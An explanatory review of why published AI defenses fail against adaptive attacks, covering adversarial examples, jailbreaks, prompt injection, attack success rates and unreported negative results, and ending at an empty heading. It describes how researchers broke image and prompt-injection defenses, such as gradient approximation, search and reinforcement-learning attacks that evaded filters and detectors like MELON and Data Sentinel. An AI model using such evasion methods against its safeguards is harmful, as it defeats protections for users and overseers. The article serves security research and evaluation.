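# Publishing failed AI defenses and how negative results shape safety practice

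## What is a failed defense, and how is failure shown?

In AI security, a defense is a method for stopping people from misusing an AI system, manipulating it or making it fail. Some defenses filter a model's inputs or outputs. Others change the model's training or add instructions alongside the user's request. A defense that runs in a deployed product is usually called a safeguard. Researchers tend to publish a defense with a test in which most of the attacks that used to succeed now fail.

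A defense has failed if it does not provide the protection its makers claimed against the attacker they had in mind. A negative result is a finding, by the makers or anyone else, that a method did not work. Engineers and companies choose what to build on based on the results they hear about, so it matters which negative results become public and how people respond to them.

### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, mentions the standard illustration, in which altered images made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

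A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, a developer might tell an AI homework tutor to give hints but never final answers. A pupil could jailbreak the tutor by proposing a game in which it plays a careless teacher, and so get the answer.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads to make it act against its user's wishes. The user is the victim and may never notice, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether planted text can make a model print a fixed phrase instead of the answer the user wanted. StruQ's developers had used the same harmless goal to test their defense.

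### Threat models and success rates

A claim that a defense works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the attacker can inspect the model's internal workings, see the scores the model gives to each possible output, or see only the finished text. For agents that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets the attacker rewrite a pop-up and restyle pages the attacker controls, but gives the attacker no control over the user's task, the agent's prompt or the defense.

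*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defense that sits between user and model and sees only the text of the prompt. The paper distinguishes attackers who don't know the defense exists, attackers who know it exists but not what rule it applies, and attackers who know the rule and can optimize against it. It tests the defense only against the first kind and explicitly claims no robustness against the third. If someone who knew the rule broke AlcaTRAz, the defense would not have failed by the definition above, because the paper never promised protection against that attacker. A company that had installed it without reading the threat model might still consider it a failure.

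The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of either tries or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ widely when each test case allows many tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this formula to a published jailbreak study that allowed 392 tries per request. If an attack has a 1% chance of success per try, the same attack on the same model has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

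Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives both kinds of figure for one experiment. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with the safeguards specific to prompt injection switched off. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. (If every attempt had had the same 9.26% chance, 200 attempts would have broken practically every scenario. Nine held out, so the successes must have clustered in the easier ones.)

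Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success, and with thousands of responses to read, researchers often leave that to another model, the judge. Let α be the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will then average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures it mistakes for successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates still come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes lean toward "success" on one system and toward "failure" on the other. Nor is this a worry only on paper. When *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) put the same 310,000 responses before two automated judges, they agreed on 87.6% of them. And a definition of success can be perfectly exact and still worthless: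 one could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out.

### Static and adaptive testing

A static evaluation tests a defense on a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and revised until it works or the budget runs out. A person or a program can do the revising by repeatedly proposing candidate attacks, scoring how close each came to working, and using the promising ones to propose the next batch. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in every case they tried, including some in which the programs had failed.

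Static and adaptive attacks can give very different results for the same defense. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses that make the user's instructions more prominent, so that planted instructions distract the model less. Attack success rates were as low as 1% on a benchmark's static attacks, but above 95% against both defenses with the team's adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Across the defenses it tested on one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the best static attacks and 41.8% for the best adaptive ones.

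Static tests make defenses look better than they are, partly because many authors design their defenses with known attacks in mind, or even train on them. The model may also already resist the attack without a defense. In one run from the benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026), the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any defense added to that model, even one that does nothing, would get a near-perfect score.

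### Why the strongest attacker sets the standard

Security researchers judge a defense by its worst case, whereas in most of engineering and machine learning a component that works 99 times in 100 is respectable. They do so because the attacker chooses which case to try and can keep trying. A successful attack is also easy to repeat. In an example from Anthropic, an attacker can send the same email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes and compromise every susceptible agent that summarizes it. Because they judge by the worst case, evaluators also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defense secure if an attacker could get past it in a day with a cluster of rented processors.

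One can object that few real attackers are like this. Anthropic calls its own test deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every further attempt. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters they broke can still stop unsophisticated attacks. The objection seems right. A test against the strongest attacker shows whether a defense will hold against someone who makes an effort, but not how much harm it prevents in ordinary use. Still, a paper that calls its method robust without qualification encourages readers to believe that it will hold against such an effort.

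### Broken can be shown, sound cannot

A test can show that a defense is broken, but not that it is sound. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show that a system is secure, because "secure" is a claim about everything that might yet happen, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Herley mentions using a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which could mean that the password is good enough or that nobody has tried to break it. The most an evaluation can do, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

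Surviving a large number of attacks does not prove that a defense is secure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups meant to keep secrets from leaking against an adaptive attacker. Only one held, a filter in ordinary program code that checks each response before the user sees it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were random draws from a fixed pool, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.02% of the pool would get through. But the next attacker may use attacks from outside that pool. It is fair to describe the filter as not broken so far after a serious attempt, which is quite a good result.

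An attempt to break a defense can also fail because the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a training method against prompt injection, used an automated optimizer to attack defended models, including its own. In most setups the optimizer never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and could not improve. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and restricts its claims to static attacks.

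A mathematical proof can rule out failures in a way that testing can't, but only within the proof's assumptions. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* of the contest for a new encryption standard discusses DFC, a cipher that its designers had proved secure against certain attacks in a certain mathematical model. Other cryptographers then attacked reduced versions of it using methods outside that model. *The HACMS program*, a review of work on software free of exploitable bugs, reports a more encouraging result for CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. A tester found bugs in it, but they were in a part that the proof left out and in the assumptions about hardware. In the part that the proof covered, six years of processor time spent on testing turned up none of the errors common in other compilers.

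A single successful attack refutes the claim that a defense stops everything, but defense papers more often claim a low attack success rate, say 2%, which one success doesn't contradict. To refute that claim, a critic needs a high success rate from attacks within the threat model, and a person must have checked the successes. *Depth, Not Breadth* combines attack techniques that SAGE, a jailbreak defense, withstands one at a time. The results refute the impression that SAGE stops jailbreaks in general, which a reader could easily take from its reported 99% defense success rate. The paper notes that they don't contradict the 99% itself, which was measured on other attacks.

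### Four kinds of negative result, and who hears of them

**Authors drop their own idea.** They try a defense and find that it doesn't work. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defense to try to break it themselves, and anyone who does so honestly will produce such negative results. Usually only the authors and their close colleagues learn of them. Researchers have little incentive to write them up, as Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes of mainstream AI research.

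Sometimes other researchers break a defense after it is published. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) is a recent example. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, and the new attack targets both the model's refusals and the detector. In one setting, the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time without the detector flagging a single harmful request. Against the full system, its success rate reached 30.7%. Someone who finds only the original JBShield paper won't know about these results.

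**A replication fails.** Another team repeats the original test under the original conditions, with no new attack, and gets a different number. Clear cases are hard to find for defenses. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The closest example concerns an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran a study which had found that certain settings for how randomly a model picks its words leave it more open to jailbreaks. When they counted one try per request, the success rate was about 20% under all but the most random settings. Most of the reported advantage came from counting the best of many tries. They say in a footnote that this partly contradicts the original study, so readers who skip footnotes will miss it.

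**A developer finds its deployed safeguard weak.** In the Anthropic experiment described above, safeguards against prompt injection cut the success rate from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%, but the attacker still got through at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. The company's staff and any outside tester it has hired, in this case Gray Swan, are the first to know about such a weakness. The public knows about this one because Anthropic published the figures. Otherwise, outsiders would have had to attack the product to find out.

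### An invented example of selection

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers devise 100 defenses, 10 of which work, and put them all through a static test. The test passes 95% of the working defenses (a judge will sometimes misread a response) and 60% of the rest. On average, 9.5 working defenses and 54 others pass, so only 15% of the passing defenses work. An adaptive test that also passes 95% of the working defenses but only 5% of the rest would pass 14 on average, and 68% of those would work.

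| | Work | Don't work | Total | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devised | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| Pass the static test | 9.5 | 54 | 63.5 | 15% |
| Fail the static test | 0.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 1% |
| Pass the adaptive test | 9.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 68% |

Suppose next that nobody reports the 36.5 defenses that failed the static test. Researchers call such unpublished studies the file drawer. Readers see only the 63.5 defenses that passed, each with a good score. Of these, 15% work whether or not the failures are published, but without the failures readers can't work that out. A reader who knew that 63.5% of all defenses passed, and who had a fair idea of the test's error rates, could solve 0.95*w* + 0.60(1 − *w*) = 0.635 for the share *w* of all defenses that work and correctly get 10%. Without the failures, the pass rate looks like 100%, and readers would naturally conclude that nearly every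 defense works.

When failures go unpublished, readers also miss the test's more reliable results. Of the 36.5 defenses that failed, 36 really don't work, so a "fail" is correct almost 99% of the time, compared with 15% for a "pass".

Duplicated effort can lower the share of published defenses that work. Suppose other teams, unaware of the failures, retry the same 36.5 ideas on a fresh list of attacks, with the same odds of passing. About 22 will now pass and be published, and the share of published defenses that work will fall from 15% to about 12%.

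An adaptive test fails 86 defenses, compared with 36.5 for the static test. If authors kept reporting only the defenses that passed, adaptive testing would make the published record much more reliable but much less complete, because more failures would go unpublished.

These figures all assume that 10 in 100 defenses work. If 50 in 100 did, 61% of the defenses that passed the static test would actually work, compared with 95% of those that passed the adaptive test.

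## How often do published defenses turn out not to work?

The invented example assumed that 10 in 100 defenses work. Real evidence comes from a few studies in which researchers collected published defenses and attacked each one. They broke nearly all of them, but they chose which defenses to attack, so the failure rate among all published defenses could be lower.

### Image classifiers

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, mostly without success. Some turned to detecting and rejecting the altered images, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them.

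The researchers tested the ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how its makers trained it but can't inspect the trained detector. Six did much worse than their makers had believed even against the first attacker, who should be easy to stop. Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

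Grosse and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier with an extra category for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defense. When Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at this classifier, they succeeded every time and had to alter the images only 10% more than before the retraining.

Carlini and Wagner considered one detector "not completely broken". It runs an image through the network many times, switching off different random parts on each run, and flags the image if the answers vary. The detector still caught 60% of the images altered by their first attack designed for it, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported a defense that works. They then rewrote the attack to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On small color photographs, the attack now had to change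 the image about five times as much, but the changes were still too small for a person to notice.

A year later came a more general explanation of why so many defenses had looked good. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter or darker. An attacker with access to the model can compute the gradient, nudge every pixel in the harmful direction, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Some defenses leave the attacker without a usable gradient. The procedure then stalls and the defense looks strong, although the adversarial examples are still there and the attacker has merely lost the usual way of finding them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this effect obfuscated gradients. It comes in three forms:

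- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defense contains an operation that moves in jumps.
- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next, because the defense adds randomness.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit, because the defense adds a very long chain of computation.

A defense called thermometer encoding shows how gradients shatter. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on/off values, and more of them are on when the pixel is brighter. Most small changes in brightness don't flip any of these values, so the gradient an attacker would follow is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the model, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. The defended classifier had kept 50% accuracy under its makers' attack, but the new attack reduced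 that to 0%.

The same trick works on defenses that clean up an image before classifying it. Call the cleaning step *g* and the classifier *f*. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, and the attacker can compute the gradient as if *g* did nothing:

∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*(*z*), evaluated at *z* = *g*(*x*).

Each step is slightly off, but the errors matter little over many steps. Where the defense adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Xie and colleagues proposed resizing and padding images at random, and dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and averaging the gradient reduced that to 0.0%.

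Athalye and colleagues examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that was said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but came with no mathematical proof. Seven of these nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partially, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. (The researchers behind one of the seven said they had meant it only as a way of characterizing adversarial examples, not as a defense.) Each attack stayed within the threat model set by the paper it targeted.

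Each of these nine defenses came with a claim that it could withstand attackers who knew how it worked. According to *AutoDojo*, in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

### Defenses for AI agents

When language models began to read email and use tools for their users, researchers proposed a new set of defenses, this time against prompt injection. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) implemented eight of them in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Three of the eight are meant to detect planted instructions. Four change what the model reads, by warning it about planted instructions, putting markers around outside text, repeating the user's request after that text, or paraphrasing the text. The last trains the model to ignore planted instructions.

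Zhan and colleagues ran 100 test cases on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and gave the attacker full access to the agent and its defenses. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense they tested on either agent. A detector trained to recognize injections caught 61% of ordinary injections, but 1% of the adaptive ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

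Without any defense, ordinary injections had succeeded against the Llama agent only 9% of the time. Success rates were higher with the defenses in place because the attack had changed. A fairer comparison keeps the defense fixed. Paraphrasing held the success rate on the Llama agent to 8% when the attacker optimized a string of text with no defense in mind, but the rate was 54% when the attacker optimized the string to get past paraphrasing.

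These models are old and weak by today's standards, and few real attackers can inspect the agent they are attacking. Zhan and colleagues also attacked each defense alone, so their results don't show how well combining the defenses would have worked.

### Twelve defenses and four ways to attack them

The broadest test so far is the one by Nasr and colleagues, whose members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They released it in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues later published it at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They chose twelve recent defenses to cover a wide range of techniques:

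- Three work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimized to block jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that screen text for attacks.
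- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarize the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have been the reason for it, so the material probably contains an injection.

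The team had four families of attack and used whichever seemed most promising against each defense. Gradient attacks adapt a method used on images, but they are unreliable on text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes attack texts and receives the defended system's response and a score. Each session lasts five rounds, with 32 sessions per test case, and training then makes the model more likely to produce texts like those that scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts and has a language model write variations on the better ones, for up to 800 tries per case.

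The last family of attacks came from people. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They worked on 40 challenges in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks, and didn't know whether a defense was in place. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded on 69% of them, but this compares many people with a single run of the program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

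The original papers for most of the twelve defenses reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign's reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. *Revisiting JBShield* mentions that Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% against Circuit Breakers with three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Data Sentinel missed the attack in every case. Against MELON on one model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% with it. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with an attack success rate of 71%.

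Nasr and colleagues also ran the search attack on undefended models, which shows what each defense contributed. Here are the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defense | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
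| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The broken defenses failed in quite different ways. Spotlighting did almost nothing on this model, even against the static attack. (The 1% success rate quoted earlier is for a different base model, on which the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting.) MELON and PIGuard stopped the static attack completely. PIGuard also stopped a fair share of the adaptive attacks, but it cut the agent's task completion rate from 74% to 39%, which leaves the agent not much use.

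Meta SecAlign is a version of the model Llama 3.3 70B with extra training. That training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but the search attack still succeeded 96% of the time, down from 100%. The search did become a little harder, typically needing 37 tries to find its first success, up from 14.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defenses are no more robust than an undefended model. Their results support this for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-5 Mini, where the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% with Spotlighting. With about 80 test cases, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. They expect that a larger attack budget would bring high success rates on GPT-5 Mini too, which may well be right, but they didn't test it.

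The contest results are another reason not to treat all twelve defenses alike. In the one scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place. Reducing successes from about one in nine tries to one in 250 is of some use, at least if failed attempts have a downside for the attacker.

### Why the original tests looked good

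Many of the original tests used fixed lists of attacks, and some defenses were developed using similar lists. RPO's wording, for instance, was optimized against existing attacks.

A fixed list of attacks is also a weak test because attacks that work on one model often fail on another, regardless of the defense. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) recorded 62 successful attacks on three leading models and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded on, and in 12% of trials against the other two. A developer who tests a new system on attacks collected from old ones should therefore expect a low success rate even if the system has no effective defense.

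The replay was a side experiment in a benchmark that measures how much an attacker gains by learning. Each of its 21 scenarios gives an agent a task and a rule, such as not revealing a password, and lets an attacking model write part of what the agent reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers earlier ones, while the agent starts each round with no memory of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

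| Defending model | Attacker succeeds in round 1 | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The abstract that Jain and colleagues have on the site of the conference ICML 2026 gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Repetition alone explains little of the gain from making 15 attempts instead of one, although more attempts do raise the chance of success, as the formula in the previous section implies. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts with one that couldn't, and gave both 15 attempts. The attacker with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, while the one without won none. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would have found more failures. The benchmark tests models rather than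 published defenses, so it doesn't add to the count of broken defenses, but it suggests that an evaluation that stops after one attempt can miss almost all failures.

Some defense developers went beyond fixed lists of attacks and ran automated ones, but these were usually generic and had small compute budgets. A popular choice is GCG, a gradient method that searches for a string of odd-looking text. Its standard setting takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because this takes so much compute, few researchers run GCG for long or adapt it to the defense they are testing. When it fails, the defense may be strong, or GCG may just be a weak attack. Data Sentinel had passed this kind of test. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues, which works with readable text, typically needed between 13 and 110 tries for its first success.

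Something similar had happened with images. Several of the detectors from 2017 had been tested mainly against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient. Carlini and Wagner point out that its inventors designed it to make a point about how neural networks behave, not as a strong attack. Many of the detectors had also been tested only on handwritten digits, and the one that did best on digits was useless on color photographs.

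Unreliable automatic grading is a good reason to distrust a success rate, high or low, but it explains much less of the gap between the original results and the later ones than fixed lists and weak attacks do. Nasr and colleagues warn that adversarial text can fool a model used as a judge. In their tests of StruQ, the attacking model learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defense, so the team checked its successes by hand. Such errors make a defense look worse than it is, so they can't explain why the original results were so good. Errors in the other direction also happen. Jain and colleagues note that their checks can miss a secret that a model reveals while refusing.

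### What the counts can and can't tell

| Study | How the researchers chose the defenses | Attacked | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | The first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples | 10 | 10, one of them not completely |
| Athalye and colleagues | Every ICLR 2018 paper claiming to withstand full access, without a proof | 9 | 6, and 1 partially |
| Zhan and colleagues | A "representative and practical subset" | 8 | 8 |
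| Nasr and colleagues | A wide range of techniques | 12 | 12 |

The last two columns can't be added together to show that 37 of 39 published defenses don't work. The Protect AI detector and prompt sandwiching appear in both of the recent studies, so the sum would count them twice. The 39 also aren't a random sample of published defenses.

If the twelve defenses in the study by Nasr and colleagues were a random sample, twelve failures out of twelve would show with 95% confidence that at least 78% of all such defenses fail. But suppose, with invented numbers, that only 40 of 100 published defenses are breakable, and that experienced attackers can usually tell from a paper which ones those are. If they pick twelve of the 40, they will also break twelve out of twelve. Nothing suggests that Nasr and colleagues went looking for easy targets, and several of the defenses they chose were well known.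 However, they left out a whole class of defenses, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is a sensible reason to skip them, but it means the twelve aren't representative of all defenses.

Publication bias may skew the count further toward broken defenses, because a team that spends a month failing to break a famous defense has much less to report than a team that succeeds. Readers may never hear that the defense survived.

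The study by Athalye and colleagues is the best of the four for estimating a rate, because the conference's reviewers, not the attackers, decided which papers it included. Seven out of nine is 78%, but nine is a small sample. If those papers are treated as a random sample of similar work, meaning defenses for image classifiers accepted at a selective conference around 2018, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 94%. Carlini and Wagner also used a fixed rule to select the detectors they attacked, but those detectors all belonged to one approach, which may have been a bad one.

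The counts could also understate how often defenses fail, because they leave out defenses that nobody has seriously attacked. The makers of those defenses can keep reporting their original numbers.

The studies don't give a failure rate for published defenses as a whole, but they support the narrower conclusion that a defense's success against static attacks or unmodified generic ones is a very poor guide to how it will fare against a determined attacker. This has held for images and text, for detectors and trained models, and for teams using quite different attacks. *AutoDojo* extends the evidence to a weaker attacker, one that learns only whether an attack succeeded and isn't told which defense it faces. On GPT-4o mini, five of the ten defenses tested kept the static attack's success rate near zero, but the adaptive attack made headway against four of those five. Against PIGuard, the success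 rate rose from 0% to 28%, still far below the 71% reached on a stronger model with a better-informed attacker.

### What has held up better

Two of the nine ICLR defenses kept their promises, and both used adversarial training. In the version by Madry and colleagues, the model learns from adversarial examples that a program makes afresh throughout training, against the model as it currently stands. Formally, training looks for the weights θ that minimize

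E [ max over δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ],

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, and δ any change to the image within a set limit. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the defense, so the model never gets to settle into resisting one particular list. Nasr and colleagues regard this as the only kind of adversarial training that has given meaningful robustness. StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers all trained on attacks too, but on attacks prepared by rules of thumb or weaker optimization.

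The effectiveness of adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding's developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack, but they trained against a comparatively weak attack of their own. Athalye and colleagues reduced the combined defense's accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

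Adversarial training, the best defense in the group, achieves 47% accuracy on its own on a standard set of small color photographs when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 256. An ordinary network under the same attack gets almost none right. Na and colleagues claimed only modest robustness for their variant, the other surviving defense, and Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 15% with pixel changes limited to about half that size. Adversarial training is also hard to carry out on large image collections, and training a model against one kind of alteration gives it only limited protection against others.

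Deployed image models remain easy to fool. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a 2016 technique to alter images with ordinary gradient steps computed on public models, then sent them to commercial models they couldn't inspect. Across six models, they got a model to mistake one person for another or accept indecent images between 22% and 100% of the time. They call the problem "still largely unsolved".

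Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Athalye and colleagues left out the two that appeared at ICLR 2018, so their absence from the list of broken defenses isn't evidence that they survived an attack. A valid proof is better evidence than surviving an attack, but it doesn't cover larger changes or different kinds of change. It is also hard to see what the limit would be for prompt injection, where the attacker can write anything. The word "provable" in a paper's title, as in MELON's, doesn't guarantee much by itself.

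For agents, the better results have come from rules that the model can't override. One example is the output filter that held in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Of the five defenses in the AutoDojo tests, only Progent largely held. It restricts an agent to actions that fit the user's request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups it with CaMeL, FIDES and other systems that enforce security outside the model. Reported results for several of these systems show almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but AgentDojo's own attacks are static, so those results alone don't show how the systems would fare against an attacker who adapts.

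Simpler measures can help in some scenarios. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the agent's instructions, telling it to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. The success rate of an attacker who could adapt fell from 41% to 26% over six scenarios. It fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on forged authority. In the scenario about keeping a password secret, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change.

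The stricter defenses make the agent less useful. If the agent must fix its plan before reading anything, it can't do a task whose steps depend on what it reads, and Nasr and colleagues say this noticeably reduces what such agents can do. Rules about permitted actions need a clear statement of what the user wants, such as a request to pay a particular sum to a particular account. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded far more often on tasks without one, such as a request to deal with whatever is in an email.

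## How many failures go unreported, and why?

Nobody seems to have counted the AI defenses that researchers tried but never published. A count would require a list of every defense they tried. Medicine has something close to that, because researchers register clinical trials before the results are known. AI defenses have no such registry, so when a team builds a filter and abandons it because it fails, there may be no public record of the attempt.

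The only figure for AI defenses themselves comes from a passing remark in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, where Carlini (2024) mentions having broken over 30 published defenses and "another dozen or so unpublished ones". By that count, roughly a quarter of the defenses Carlini broke were unpublished, but Carlini doesn't explain where those came from or why they were never published. An outside attacker will usually never see a defense that its authors drop after their own tests, so the dozen is a poor guide to how many of those there are.

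### A pilot study of ten papers

The closest thing to a measurement is Navaie's pilot study of what published AI alignment papers report and leave out. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave acceptably even under adversarial conditions. Navaie preregistered the full study on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans. The plan is to randomly sample at least 30 papers from four areas: training models on human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, the study of models' inner workings, and robustness. Two people will judge each paper on five yes-or-no markers.

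The results published in July 2026 cover ten papers, and Navaie was the only person who judged them. Four were about human feedback, three about red-teaming and evaluation, two about inner workings and one about robustness. Navaie explains what two of the markers require and only names the other three.

| Marker | What earns a yes | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial reporting | Named only | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
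| Transparency and disclosure | Named only | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | Citing a replication, outside audit or external red-team study of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Stated limitations or remaining risk | Discussing limitations in more than stock phrases | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reporting completeness | Named only | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Reporting completeness is the marker most relevant to unreported failures. It probably resembles an item in the same paper's scoring scheme that gives full marks only to authors who report failures and null results alongside successes. Navaie applied the scheme to eight influential papers, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report and the adversarial training paper by Madry and colleagues. All eight scored zero on the principle that contains this item, but that principle also covers conflicts of interest and procedures for correcting errors,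 and the scorers chose the lower mark when in doubt.

Ten papers are too few to support strong conclusions. One yes in ten is compatible with a true rate of 2% or 40%. The figure for adversarial reporting depends entirely on the mix of papers, because all four papers on red-teaming and robustness got a yes and the other six got a no. There is also no way to tell how often a second judge would have disagreed.

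Navaie thinks the pilot does establish that independent verification can't be common, because the top of its interval is only 28%. That seems too strong, since a practice found in more than one paper in four would be fairly common, and the marker only covers outside checks that the paper itself cites. Most outside checks come after publication, when the paper can no longer cite them. For example, the paper by Madry and colleagues got half marks for independent verification in the scoring exercise, although Athalye and colleagues attacked its defense in 2018 and found that it held up.

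The full study will give better numbers and may show how often authors leave failed experiments out of their papers. But it too will cover only published papers, so it can't show how many defenses never became papers.

### Following 221 studies to publication

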